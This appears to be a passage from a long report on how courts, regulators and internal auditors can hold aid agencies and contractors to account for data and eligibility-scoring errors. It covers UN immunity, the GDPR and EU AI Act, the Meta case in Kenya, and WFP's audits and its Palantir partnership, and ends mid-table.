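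Data is safe from all of these routes only if the agency never collected it or has already deleted it. Agencies need some records to feed people, but they can ask what the worst plausible future holder would do with each item, much as the Afghan judges did when they left their profession off an identity form. They can also ask whether aid would suffer without that item.

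## Which laws and courts can reach these systems?

Some of the records an aid agency has to keep will be wrong. Whether anyone outside the agency can make it correct them depends mostly on what kind of organisation the agency is, and much less on the tool it used or the harm the tool did.

Suppose an armed movement captured a town of 30,000 people several years ago. The movement runs the police and the courts, while the recognised government works from another city. Before losing the town, that government passed a data protection law, but it never appointed a regulator. Four organisations in the town use the same eligibility tool, a proxy means test. A UN agency uses it to decide who gets food, a Dutch charity to decide who gets cash grants, and an American contractor to choose houses for repair under a US government programme. The movement's welfare office uses it to decide who gets fuel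 vouchers.

A widow with four children applies to all of them. Her record still lists her dead husband as employed, so the tool overestimates what the family spends, and all four turn her down.

| Operator | Law that applies | Who could enforce it | What the widow can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency | Its own rules and the UN's immunity treaties | No court, unless the UN waives immunity | Appeal to the agency itself |
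| Dutch charity | EU data protection law | The Dutch data protection authority and Dutch courts | Ask for her data, have it corrected, complain from abroad, sue |
| American contractor | US contract and injury law | The US government as customer; US courts | Sue in the United States, with poor prospects |
| The movement | Its own decrees; human rights law | International bodies, for grave abuses only | Petition the office that refused her |

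The recognised government's data protection law also applies on paper to everyone in the town except the UN agency.

### The UN agency

The widow cannot sue the UN agency in any court. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives the UN "immunity from every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives it in a particular case. UNHCR relies on this treaty as part of the UN. A 1947 convention gives similar protection to specialised agencies such as the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). WFP, a joint programme of the UN and the FAO, can rely on both conventions. A judge would have to dismiss the widow's claim without considering whether her husband was alive.

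Immunity also blocks inspection, because the 1946 convention makes the UN's archives inviolable wherever they are. No court or regulator could order the agency to open its household records or reveal the tool's weights. UNHCR has published data protection principles, but Rioseco (2020), in *The Promise and Peril of Biometrics in Delivering Humanitarian Aid*, points out that they create no binding obligations. Rioseco adds that human rights law is hard to apply to an agency running a camp because it assumes a state is in charge.

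The 1946 convention was meant to leave people some recourse. Section 29 obliges the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for disputes of a private law character, and the 1947 convention contains an equivalent duty. The UN routinely does this for suppliers through arbitration clauses in their contracts, and it settles many claims over ordinary damage such as traffic accidents. So the firm that sold the agency the eligibility tool could take an unpaid invoice to arbitration. The widow could not do the same for her food, because the agency would probably answer that allocating aid is a public task and so her complaint is not a private law matter. The convention does not define the term, and in practice the UN decides for itself which claims qualify.

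### Haiti and the duty to settle claims

The hardest test of that duty so far came from cholera victims in Haiti. The epidemic began in October 2010 and killed about 10,000 people. The victims alleged that the UN had brought in peacekeepers from Nepal, where cholera was surging, without testing them, and had stationed them at a base whose sewage leaked into a tributary of the Artibonite. Tens of thousands of people drank from the Artibonite.

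Lawyers for about 5,000 victims first took their claims to the UN. In 2013 the UN refused to consider them, saying they would involve a review of political and policy matters. The victims then sued in New York. The UN did not appear in court, but the US government asked the judge to dismiss the case, and he did.

The victims mainly argued on appeal that the UN could claim immunity only if it had offered another way to settle the dispute. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected this argument. The treaty names one exception to immunity, an express waiver, and the judges inferred that there were no others. They also noted that drafters normally write "if" or "provided that" to make one promise depend on another, and that no such words connect the sections on immunity and settlement. The UN had told the International Court of Justice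 in 1998 that its immunity does not leave a claimant without a remedy. The judges read this as showing, at most, that the UN regards settlement as an obligation, not as a condition of immunity.

The victims also argued that the UN had broken the convention and so lost its benefits. The court did not decide whether it had, because it held that individuals cannot complain of a breach unless a state objects, and no state had. If a state did object, the convention would send its dispute with the UN to the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both must accept as decisive. Haiti never asked for one, and a government that depends on UN help has little reason to start such a dispute.

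European judges have been more willing to link immunity to whether claimants have another remedy, but not for the UN. Courts in France and Italy have refused immunity to other international organisations partly because the claimants had no other forum, but the Second Circuit declined to follow those decisions because they concerned other agreements. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the UN's immunity from a suit by relatives of the men murdered at Srebrenica, although the relatives had no alternative forum. A second group of cholera victims also lost in the Second Circuit, in *LaVenture v. United Nations*.

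In August 2016, the day before the *Georges* ruling, news broke that the UN had acknowledged a role in the outbreak. It apologised that December and set out to raise $400 million over two years. By the end of 2025, according to UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026), donors had paid $21.9 million, about 5% of the target, into the UN's trust fund for this effort. The US aid agency gave nearly half of that. Nobody contributed in 2025, and the fund had 56 cents left at the end of the year.

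The UN also chose community projects over payments to victims. UN News reported that a group of UN human rights experts objected, saying that some victims wanted money and that development projects do not replace reparations. Their complaint shows that insiders can criticise the UN freely, but it did not lead to any payments.

The widow's claim is much weaker than the cholera victims'. Cholera had killed thousands of people, and the victims had strong scientific evidence, experienced lawyers and worldwide press coverage, but they never got a hearing on the facts. Political pressure got them an apology and some water projects, and one family missing from a food list could not create that pressure.

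### Organisations that rely on American law

In 2019 the US Supreme Court took a narrower view of immunity for international organisations protected in the United States by a statute instead of the UN's treaty. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, had financed a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. People living nearby sued the IFC over air, land and water pollution, according to Justia's summary of *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019).

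A 1945 US statute gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. That immunity was virtually absolute in 1945, but Congress has since allowed people to sue foreign governments over commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The International Finance Corporation argued that it still had the immunity of 1945. The Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that an international organisation's immunity changes with that of foreign governments, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp*. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that the court should have given more weight to the statute's purpose and the consequences of changing the rule.

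The villagers won the point of law but lost the case, because lower courts later found that it was essentially about conduct in India, not in the United States. The Supreme Court declined to hear it again in 2022. That same year, however, an appeals court in Washington let a group of Cuban doctors go ahead with a claim that the Pan American Health Organization had passed Brazil's payments for their work to the Cuban government through an American bank account.

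The ruling does not affect the UN, because an organisation's own treaty overrides the 1945 statute when it sets a different level of immunity. It does cover the Red Cross, which the statute protects. If the Red Cross ran the food programme in the town, the widow would still have to show that her complaint was about commercial activity in the United States. Licensing software from an American firm is commercial, but the decision to refuse her food harmed her, and giving food away is not commercial.

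### The Dutch charity

The widow's best chance is with the charity, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to it. The regulation covers personal data that an organisation handles in the context of its establishment in the EU, "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not". Her nationality and address make no difference, so the charity owes her the same duties that it owes a donor in Utrecht.

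She can ask what data it holds about her, and it normally has a month to answer. She can then have the entry about her husband corrected, which would probably be enough to get her the grant. The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if whoever uses the score relies on it heavily. The eligibility tool works in much the same way. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complicated formula does not count as one.

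An organisation can make such automated decisions if the person explicitly consents, but a hungry family can rarely consent freely. A careful charity would therefore assign a staff member to review each refusal of aid, with the authority to overrule the score.

If the charity ignores the widow, she can complain for free to the Dutch data protection authority, which fined the Tax Administration over childcare benefits. The authority can demand documents, order changes and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. She can also sue in a Dutch court for any damage she can prove, and a non-profit group can act for her.

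Several things could still stop her. She may not know that the charity is Dutch or that the law exists. If a locally registered partner chose the recipients, that partner may be the data controller, and without a European office it is probably outside the GDPR. The regulator has limited staff and cannot send inspectors to the town, although many of the relevant files will be at the charity's headquarters. European regulators do not appear to have fined any charity over how it chose aid recipients abroad, so it is unclear how actively they would pursue a case like hers.

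Legal protection also weakens when organisations share data. The charity needs a legal basis to pass its household list to the UN agency, because the GDPR's transfer rules cover international organisations as well as foreign countries. Once the agency has the list, its immunity applies, and the EU's board of data regulators accepts that the GDPR does not override it. People could therefore use the GDPR to have an error corrected in the charity's copy of the list, but not in the agency's.

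### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives the widow only limited help. It applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, to organisations established in the EU that use them, and to foreign companies and users if the system's output is used in the EU. It therefore covers the charity. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes foreign authorities and international organisations, but only when they use AI for police and judicial cooperation with Europe. Even without an exclusion, the Act does not reach a UN agency that scores families outside Europe, or the movement.

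Most of the Act's requirements, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include tools that decide eligibility for essential public assistance, but only when used by public authorities or on their behalf. A charity spending its own donors' money is not a public authority, so it could run a scoring tool with fewer duties under the Act than a Dutch town hall using identical software. A charity that distributes a ministry's money might be covered, though no court has settled this.

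The Act also gives some people a right to an explanation of a high-risk decision, but only if they are in the EU. Anyone may report a suspected breach to the national authority that supervises AI products, so the widow could complain but could not demand an answer about her own case.

The Act's bans on a few practices have applied since February 2025. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as deciding benefit eligibility, were due to apply in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. If the tool is a plain regression, the Act may never cover it, because the Commission considers some regressions not to be AI. The GDPR already applies to any automated handling of personal data, so it is more useful than the Act for aid decisions outside Europe.

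### The American contractor

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and state laws such as California's protect their own residents. So the widow has no right to see or correct the contractor's record. The Federal Trade Commission can act on deceptive business conduct in the United States even when the victims live abroad, but she cannot make it open a case.

She could sue for negligence in the contractor's home state, though few American lawyers would take a case over a damaged roof. She would have to persuade the judge not to send the case to her own country, show that the firm owed her a duty of care, and overcome the defences available to government contractors. In 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed one of these defences, the rule that lets federal law displace state-law claims against military contractors.

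A separate statute lets foreigners sue in federal courts over grave breaches of international law. In November 2024 a Virginia jury awarded $42 million under this statute to three Iraqis whom guards had abused at Abu Ghraib prison. The verdict, against the contractor CACI, shows that an American contractor can be held to account for torture, though it came 16 years after the men sued in 2008. The statute does not cover errors such as a wrong entry in a repair list.

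American law can also make the widow less safe. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities with a warrant or court order demand data that American technology providers store abroad. If the contractor hosts the household register, a judge in Virginia could have more power over it than anyone in her country.

### Company duties to look for harm

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN endorsed in 2011, every company should look for harm that it causes or contributes to, prevent it, and account for what it finds, a process called due diligence. In conflict areas, companies are also supposed to study how their presence affects the conflict. In the town, the contractor would ask whether a list of households without an adult man puts those women in danger, whether the movement could seize the list, and whether the cut-off gives more repairs to one side's supporters.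 The principles are not binding, so they give no one grounds to sue the contractor for failing to ask these questions.

Some European laws make part of this mandatory. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and follow a "vigilance plan", and people with a legitimate interest can ask a court to enforce it. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive goes further on paper, but legislators narrowed it before it took effect. It will apply from July 2029 to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. Legislators also dropped a planned EU-wide rule on victims' right to sue and left it to national law.

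For software, the directive's biggest limit is how it treats customers. A company must examine its own operations and its suppliers, but on the sales side it need only examine businesses that distribute, transport or store its products. A large contractor that scores households itself would have to consider the effect on the widow, but one that only sold the tool to the movement's welfare office would not. Sanctions might make that sale a crime, but a sanctions case would punish the contractor for helping the movement and would do nothing about the widow's voucher.

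### Suing a company in a third country: Meta in Kenya

If neither her own courts nor the contractor's home courts will help, the widow might try to sue in a country where the contractor does some of its work. Petitioners have been trying this against Meta in Kenya since 14 December 2022.

The case concerns the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 to 2022. Facebook posts named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and linked him to the Tigrayan armed movement. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. His son, Abrham Meareg, brought the case with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, and Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International whom posts had also targeted. They argue that Facebook's algorithm promoted hateful posts and that Meta moderated African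 content less carefully than content elsewhere. They want changes to the algorithm and to moderation, and a restitution fund for victims. allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta* puts the fund at $2.4 billion, while Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, puts it at 1.6 billion.

It took more than two years to get Meta into court. The petitioners could find no Meta address in Kenya, so in April 2023 a judge let them serve the papers in California. Meta then asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no employees in Kenya, that Kenya's constitution does not apply abroad, and that the dispute was really about Facebook's terms of service, under which users must bring claims in American courts.

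In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the High Court of Kenya ruled that it could hear the claim against Meta. The judge reasoned that the claim was about human rights and concerned acts or omissions by moderators based in Kenya, regardless of which country was affected. He found the questions about AI and human rights important enough for a bench of at least three judges. Amnesty International reports that Meta's lawyers immediately asked for permission to appeal.

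This was a modest win. Kenyan judges strike out a case at this stage only if it is hopeless, so the ruling did not decide whether Meta did anything wrong. The court's reasoning also leaves other companies a way to avoid Kenyan courts. The moderators worked for a subcontractor, Sama, which stopped the work in March 2023, three months after the petition. A Kenyan judge would have much less basis for hearing a case against a company that never puts moderators in Kenya, or that moves them somewhere with weaker courts.

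The petitioners are still waiting for a trial nearly four years after filing, and the truce in Tigray has since collapsed. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, reports that the court was due on 12 November 2026 to hear Meta's objections to new evidence. Gathimba also argues that Kenya's government, which wants outsourcing jobs, has effectively sided with the company.

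Even if the petitioners won, they would probably have to ask a Californian court to enforce any award, because Meta has few known assets in Kenya. California has a procedure for recognising foreign judgments that order a payment, but it doesn't cover orders to change an algorithm, so money may be easier to get than a change to the algorithm.

The widow could make the same argument if, for example, the contractor's data staff worked in Nairobi and had recorded her husband as employed. She would also need a group like the Katiba Institute willing to spend years on the case.

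### The movement and the absent government

The recognised government's data protection law still covers the town in theory, but no regulator exists to apply it, and the judges who would hear a case are on the other side of a front line. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters list high costs, long waits and unfairness as common barriers in fragile states' courts, even where a government controls its territory.

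Host-state law can work well when someone enforces it. In May 2025, in a case also brought by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan judge ordered Worldcoin, a foreign venture that had scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya. But authorities can also use such laws for their own ends. An authority that requires aid agencies to store data locally, or accuses them of breaking national law as the Houthis accused WFP, may mainly want the data.

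Lawyers disagree about whether the movement itself has human rights duties. Only states sign the treaties, and some governments fear that treating an armed group as bound by them would make it look legitimate. UN human rights bodies have increasingly taken the other view, that a group which controls territory and acts like a government must at least respect the rights of the people there. Afghanistan is simpler. The state ratified the treaties, and they remain in force whoever runs it, so the Taliban inherited its obligations. (The laws of war bind armed groups as well, but they have little to say about fuel vouchers.)

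Enforcement reaches only the worst conduct. In July 2025 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Taliban leaders for persecuting women and girls. No international prosecutor will take up the widow's voucher. But if the welfare office had set the tool to reject every household headed by a woman, those settings could become evidence of a policy of persecution, which is a good reason to keep a copy of them.

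Sometimes a foreign state props up the movement and can be held responsible for what it does. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible after the separatist authorities in Transnistria, a strip of Moldova, shut schools that taught in the Latin alphabet. Russia has since left the court's system. Northern Cyprus is a more hopeful example. In 2010 the same court accepted a property claims commission there as a remedy that Greek Cypriots had to try first, even though the commission operates under the law of authorities that almost no state recognises. Outsiders can therefore deal with a complaints body in unrecognised territory without recognising the people who govern it. But Turkey had a reason to set up that commission, because it was losing cases at the court, and the movement in the town has no such reason.

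### Should the UN keep its immunity?

Courts like the movement's are the best reason for UN immunity. Without it, a security chief could sue the UN agency in the town and ask for the whole household register as evidence. A judge who answers to the movement could freeze the agency's bank account until it hired the people the movement wanted. International charities have no general immunity, and in Israel they lost a court case over handing their staff lists to a party to the war. If governments could sue an agency in every country where it works, it would spend its time trying to please them.

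Money is the other reason. The lawyers for the Haitian victims asked for $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness. If the UN had paid everyone at those rates, 10,000 deaths and about 800,000 illnesses would have cost

$$10{,}000 \times \$100{,}000 + 800{,}000 \times \$50{,}000 = \$41 \text{ billion}$$

which is several times its yearly peacekeeping budget. Donors would not have made that up, so other people in need would have paid for it.

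Both arguments are sound, but they support less than the UN claims. The danger of a hostile judge justifies keeping the widow's case out of the movement's court, but an independent panel in Geneva or Nairobi could still hear it and correct a record without releasing the register to anyone. Immunity also protects agencies only from governments that respect it, and it did not stop the Houthis from detaining 38 WFP staff.

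The sums are manageable too. In 1998 the UN General Assembly capped compensation for harm by peacekeepers at $50,000 per person. At that rate, the deaths in Haiti would have cost $500 million, not far from the $400 million the UN set out to raise. Compensating for eligibility mistakes would cost far less. At $8 per person a month, the amount the neediest refugees in Kakuma received, replacing the six months of food that the widow's family of five missed would cost $240.

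A panel is of little use if it can't make the UN pay. From 2006 the UN mission that governed Kosovo had a Human Rights Advisory Panel, which heard complaints from residents and often upheld them. In 2016 it found that the mission had violated the rights of Roma families housed for years in lead-contaminated camps, and it recommended compensation. The UN instead set up a voluntary trust fund, as it had for Haiti, and donors mostly ignored it. To help the widow, a panel would need the power to make binding decisions, and the agency would have to set money aside before anyone complained.

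## How well do aid agencies oversee themselves?

No such panel exists yet, so a family that a UN agency has wrongly refused can appeal only to the agency itself. Agencies employ people to find the agencies' mistakes, and some of these people are good at it. WFP publishes enough of their work for outsiders to see what they catch and sometimes what happens afterwards.

### The chain inside a UN agency

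Five bodies share the work at WFP, and other large UN agencies have similar arrangements.

| Body | What it can see | What it publishes | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection office | Projects that colleagues bring to it | Guidance, but rarely its advice on a project | Nothing; it advises managers |
| Inspector general | Any record, system or field site | Most audit reports | Nothing directly; managers agree to actions |
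| External auditor | The accounts, and topics it selects | Reports to the board | Nothing directly, but it can refuse to approve the accounts |
| Oversight committee | What managers and auditors tell it | A yearly report | Nothing; it advises |
| Executive Board (36 states) | Whatever reaches it in reports | Its decisions | Policies, budgets and instructions to management |

The inspector general has the widest access by far. The office's auditors interview staff, test transactions and visit warehouses and camps. The managers concerned then agree to a list of actions with deadlines. If a manager misses a deadline, the auditors can report the delay but cannot impose a penalty.

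The office is also less independent than its title suggests. WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) shows that the office sends its reports to the executive director, who also approves its yearly plan. In 2025, with money short across WFP, the office cut its budget by 8.6%, froze 11 of its 92 posts and dropped five planned audits. It postponed another at management's request to avoid disrupting the job cuts. The executive director approved these changes after the oversight committee reviewed them. The inspector general told the board that the office still had sufficient independence, and there is no public evidence that anyone blocked a finding, but the executive director had a say in which parts of WFP the office audited.

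The cuts also lengthened the gaps between audits. By the end of 2025, the inspector general's office expected to audit high-risk operations every 3.1 years and low-risk ones every 13.7 years. Eighteen of WFP's 85 country offices had already gone more than ten years without an audit. The inspector general's office spent $18.8 million in 2025, about 0.2% of WFP's expenses.

WFP's board appoints a national audit office, currently Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, as external auditor for a fixed term. The auditor mainly checks the accounts. The oversight committee consists of a few outside experts who meet in Rome four times a year. According to WFP's *Annual report of the Independent Oversight Advisory Committee* (2026), its members base their observations on what managers, the external auditor and WFP's own oversight offices tell them.

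Only WFP's board can give its management an order. The board's members include governments that fund WFP and governments of countries where it works. They usually respond to an audit report by "taking note" of it.

### What auditors found in WFP's data

In November 2017 the inspector general's office finished two audits that touched on personal data, with very different results. One tested the computer controls behind SCOPE, WFP's registration system. WFP (2017) reported that controls on networks and software changes were working, and that some controls on user accounts needed strengthening, which managers had already begun. The overall rating was "some improvement needed".

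The other audit looked at how staff handled information about the people WFP feeds, and its rating was "major improvement needed". Auditors found that people had not given informed consent to the use of their data, and that staff routinely copied it without encryption or a password (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2018). The magazine mistakenly attached this rating to SCOPE, the subject of the milder audit. The news agency IRIN, now The New Humanitarian, broke the story in an article that Above Whispers reprinted as *Audit Exposes UN Food Agency Poor Data-Handling* (2018). WFP told IRIN it was "working to get ahead of the curve" and would spend more on its systems. It formally accepted the rating but pointed to its progress on data protection guidance and on rolling out SCOPE.

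The two results are compatible, because a database can have sound technical security while the staff who use it copy its contents onto memory sticks. An agency that commissions only technical audits could get good ratings for years and miss this copying.

The following June, the board took note of the previous year's oversight work, as recorded in WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2018). It observed that the work had revealed no significant weaknesses that would seriously compromise WFP's objectives, and encouraged management to "take advantage of the opportunities for improvement". The board was probably right about the weaknesses, since WFP could still feed people while mishandling their data. But it judged weaknesses by whether they threatened WFP's objectives, and a data leak could badly hurt a family in Yemen without threatening those objectives.

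Auditors returned to SCOPE in 2021. By then it held 63.8 million identities, about 20 million of them in active use, and WFP used it in 80% of the countries where it worked, according to The African Mirror. The audit's overall conclusion was "major improvement needed" (WFP, 2021), the same grade that WFP's handling of recipients' data had received four years earlier. France's Cour des comptes, then WFP's external auditor, also examined beneficiary information in WFP's *Audit report on the management of information on beneficiaries* (2021), and managers promised to review their processes and connect SCOPE to the system that plans distributions. A separate internal audit of personal data held by WFP's partner organisations also concluded "major improvement needed", although WFP described protecting this information as "a fundamental duty of care".

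Evaluators, who judge whether a programme does its job, went further than the auditors. They studied WFP's technology in five countries, including Bangladesh, Jordan and South Sudan. According to the summary published by the UN Evaluation Group (UNEG), WFP risked failing the people it serves by leaving them out of decisions about technology and shifting risks onto them.

Similar faults have kept appearing in individual countries. WFP (2024) reported gaps in the controls on registration and data processing in Niger. In 2025, its auditors raised concerns about identity management in WFP's operations in Yemen, Haiti and the Central African Republic.

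### Chad

WFP's 2026 audit of its Chad operation is the clearest example of what internal audits can achieve. WFP helped about 3.2 million people there in 2025, many of them refugees from the war in Sudan. Auditors visited for two weeks in February, sent the country office a draft in March and finished the report in April. They rated the operation "some improvement needed", but two of their eight findings were high priority (WFP, 2026).

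One high-priority finding concerned identity checks. Staff applied strong checks to refugees but not to local residents receiving short-term help, who made up half of the people on the 2025 lists. The office had also printed large numbers of ration cards that it had not handed out or properly tracked, so someone could have misused them. The other high-priority finding was that the complaints hotline, which normally takes nearly half of all feedback, had been out of order for a long time with no effective backup. Some allegations that did come in never reached the staff who should have dealt with them.

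The same report contains evidence that an earlier audit had worked. After auditors criticised the office in 2023, it spent two years rebuilding its procedures. It extended SCOPE's coverage of refugees, tightened its governance and, in July 2025, hired a risk officer. The 2026 auditors could confirm the progress because they came back within three years. The office's director had the authority to make these changes without waiting for headquarters.

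An outsider has a harder time learning whether the hotline works now. Each report shows the status of the agreed actions on the day WFP issued it. WFP's *Audit Reports* page says that WFP does not update the reports afterwards and lacks the resources to answer individual questions about audits. WFP tracks progress internally, and the oversight committee has welcomed plans for an online tool to improve this tracking. Publishing what the tool shows would take little extra work and would let a refugee group in Chad know whether to complain again.

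Publication of audits has improved, though, under outside pressure. In 2010 a UN panel criticised WFP's audit system as too restrictive (Leonzon, 2010, *UN Panel Calls for Greater WFP Audit Transparency*). Under rules its board approved in 2021, WFP now publishes internal audits unless an exception applies.

Headquarters has been slower to resolve audit actions than the operation in Chad. In its 2026 report, the oversight committee told the board that most unresolved actions were at headquarters, concentrated in accountability, oversight and IT security. It urged managers to find out what was delaying the IT fixes. Several departments usually share a headquarters system, and fixing it may take money that none of them has.

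Auditors rated WFP's network security "major improvement needed" in 2025, the year before intruders entered the Gaza food register. No public evidence connects that rating to the break-in. WFP said the breach did not affect SCOPE, so the audits of SCOPE may not have covered the Gaza register. WFP had planned to move its Palestine operation fully onto SCOPE in 2026.

### The Palantir partnership

WFP and Palantir ran a pilot in 2017 and announced a five-year partnership in February 2019, which press reports valued at $45 million. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), a letter from a coalition of campaign groups, describes the deal as "pro bono", which suggests that the $45 million was Palantir's valuation of software and labour it would donate rather than a payment by WFP. WFP also bought $2.5 million of related support from the company between 2017 and 2024.

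WFP buys and ships millions of tonnes of food a year, and its information was scattered across more than 30 separate systems, according to Domaining Africa's *New UN deal with data mining firm Palantir raises privacy concerns*, a reprint of IRIN's report. Palantir's Foundry platform copies data from such systems into one place and links the records, so a planner can follow a consignment of wheat from purchase to port, warehouse and distribution point. WFP's own version, DOTS, covered most of its supply chain by 2026.

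The 2017 pilot supported Optimus, a WFP tool that works out the cheapest basket of food that still meets people's nutritional needs. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

$$\min_{x} \sum_{j} c_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} a_{ij} x_j \ge b_i \ \text{ for every nutrient } i$$

Here $x_j$ is the amount of food $j$ in the basket, $c_j$ is the cost of buying and delivering it, $a_{ij}$ is the amount of nutrient $i$ it contains, and $b_i$ is the amount of that nutrient a person needs. In Iraq, small changes such as replacing one commodity with a similar one cut the cost of the basket by more than 10%. When WFP announced the deal, it said Optimus had already saved more than $30 million, which would pay for roughly 43 million meals at WFP's current cost of about 70 cents each. The savings figure is WFP's own, and another company's software might have saved about as much, but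 savings of this size matter to hungry people. People who favour such deals argue, as in Devex's *A fine line between data misuse and missed use*, that failing to use data can also lead to deaths.

The formula uses prices, nutrients and delivery routes but not people's names, so WFP's main assurance is plausible, at least for the supply chain.

### Which data does Palantir's software hold?

WFP has said much the same since 2019, when it stated that "there is no data-sharing" (Common Dreams, 2019). Jean-Martin Bauer, WFP's director of food security analysis, later told a UN committee session that the software processes "no beneficiary data, no personal identifying information". Management repeated this in a letter to all staff.

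Campaigners dispute this. Tech for Bad, a group that opposes ties between aid agencies and technology companies, went through WFP's reporting in 2026 and found DOTS on a list of key applications in the SCOPE "ecosystem", with "data reconciliation" as its purpose. That could mean comparing individual records, or it could mean matching totals, such as rations sent from a warehouse against rations collected, which requires no names. *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership*, a critical account by the British group Privacy International, describes the platform's data on recipients as being "in aggregate form", which would be consistent with Bauer's statement.

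Totals can still identify people. Suppose, for illustration, that a table for a camp of 2,000 households shows how many there are in each of 20 blocks, for each of 8 household sizes and 12 months of arrival. The number of cells is

$$20 \times 8 \times 12 = 1{,}920$$

so the average cell contains about one household. Anyone who knows a family's block, its size and the month it arrived could often find that family in the table and read off whatever else it records, such as a disability supplement. Statisticians deal with this by merging small cells or adding random noise to the numbers. Whether WFP does so is the kind of question that its data protection office could answer in a paragraph.

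Responsible Data's 2019 open letter to WFP warned of the risk of re-identification within days of the announcement. Its 65 signatories asked WFP to appoint outside experts to review how it carried out the partnership. Campaigners were still asking for an independent review in 2026.

Data about food can also be sensitive without identifying anybody. It shows where people have gathered and which roads still work, and Palantir's customers include the American armed forces and Israel's defence ministry. The campaigners acknowledge that there is no proof anyone has used WFP's data to restrict access to food, but they complain that nobody outside WFP could tell, because WFP has not published the contract. A legal review in 2020 reportedly flagged wording that let Palantir "utilise data for performance improvement". The wording might cover only fixing bugs, or it might let the company improve products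 it sells to armies.

### The leaked audit and the new contract

In an August 2025 report, WFP's own auditors rated the partnership's failings on privacy and risk management "high priority". They found that key privacy concerns about DOTS, raised by both staff and outsiders, had "not been adequately addressed" since the partnership began. They also found no "clearly defined exit strategy".

The public learned this from a leak. Jessica Le Masurier reported on the audit for France 24 and PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, on 7 August 2026. According to *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (Tech for Bad, 2026), a petition launched four days later, the investigation found that WFP was completing a new five-year contract and would sign it that month. *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) also reported that the exit strategy was still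 unresolved.

WFP has very likely renewed the contract, but the date and terms are not known. The coalition's September letter says WFP renewed it for five years in July, but the journalists had described the contract as unfinished in August. *Drop Palantir* (2026), published by the Association for Progressive Communications on 15 October, says more cautiously that WFP had "reportedly renewed". WFP does not seem to have confirmed the renewal publicly.

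The auditors did well. They identified the same weaknesses as the critics, and they had the access to be sure of them. WFP may have corrected some of these the following year, but no public document shows that it did. The inspector general's list for 2025 includes an audit of "Data Platforms and Governance" with the overall rating "some improvement needed". This seems likely to be the leaked report. If so, a board member who read only the ratings would have seen one of the milder grades. The oversight committee's April 2026 report to the board discussed IT governance and cybersecurity but did not name Palantir.

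### Why dependence on a supplier weakens oversight

The strongest recommendation an auditor can make is to stop using a system, but managers can seriously consider it only if they have another way to do the work. Every planning tool that staff build on a platform makes that platform harder to leave.

Suppose that leaving a platform would cost $c$ once, and that the lower risk would be worth $r$ a year over the $n$ years that the agency would otherwise stay. Leaving makes sense if

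$$r \times n > c$$

With invented figures of $3 million a year over five years, leaving is worth $15 million. If rebuilding the tools and retraining staff costs $20 million, a sensible manager would stay despite the audit finding. An exit plan would lower $c$ even if WFP never left. It would keep a list of the tools WFP would have to rebuild, require the supplier to hand over all data in formats that other software can read, and make sure that some WFP staff understood how the platform worked. If the plan halved the cost to $10 million, the same audit finding would justify leaving. The missing exit strategy was therefore among the more serious findings in the leaked report, even though it doesn't directly concern privacy.

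Dependence also makes a system harder to inspect. WFP's auditors can question WFP's staff, but the software belongs to Palantir, and the campaigners say the company's business model relies on its own engineers to keep its platforms running. The contract determines what the auditors may examine at the company. Journalists have obtained details of Palantir's work for some governments through freedom of information laws, but those laws do not apply to the UN.

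An agency that buys software normally compares bids and can ask each bidder how it would get its data back. When software is donated, there is less pressure to ask, and by the time the supplier starts charging, the agency may be unable to manage without the product.

Job cuts shrank WFP's headquarters by 21% between 2024 and March 2026, and the staff who could have built a replacement for Palantir may be among those who left. WFP is also preparing to provide supply services to other UN agencies. If it runs those services on DOTS, agencies that never chose Palantir will depend on it too.

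WFP has avoided this dependence elsewhere by building EDS, a tool that finds duplicate registrations, on open-source AI models that need no licence. WFP says the tool is up to 50% cheaper than other biometric products and saved more than $431,000 in six months in Mali. WFP could also give the code to an outside tester without asking a company's permission, and could change supplier without losing the system. The matching could still be inaccurate, or unfair to people with worn fingertips. Replacing a platform that runs most of a supply chain would be far more difficult, so EDS is a better guide to what WFP might ask for in its next system than to what it could do about the current one.

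### The agencies' data policies

Most large aid agencies have written rules on personal data, many of which resemble European law. The main difference is who can make the agency follow them.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Where an affected person can complain | Who can overrule the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
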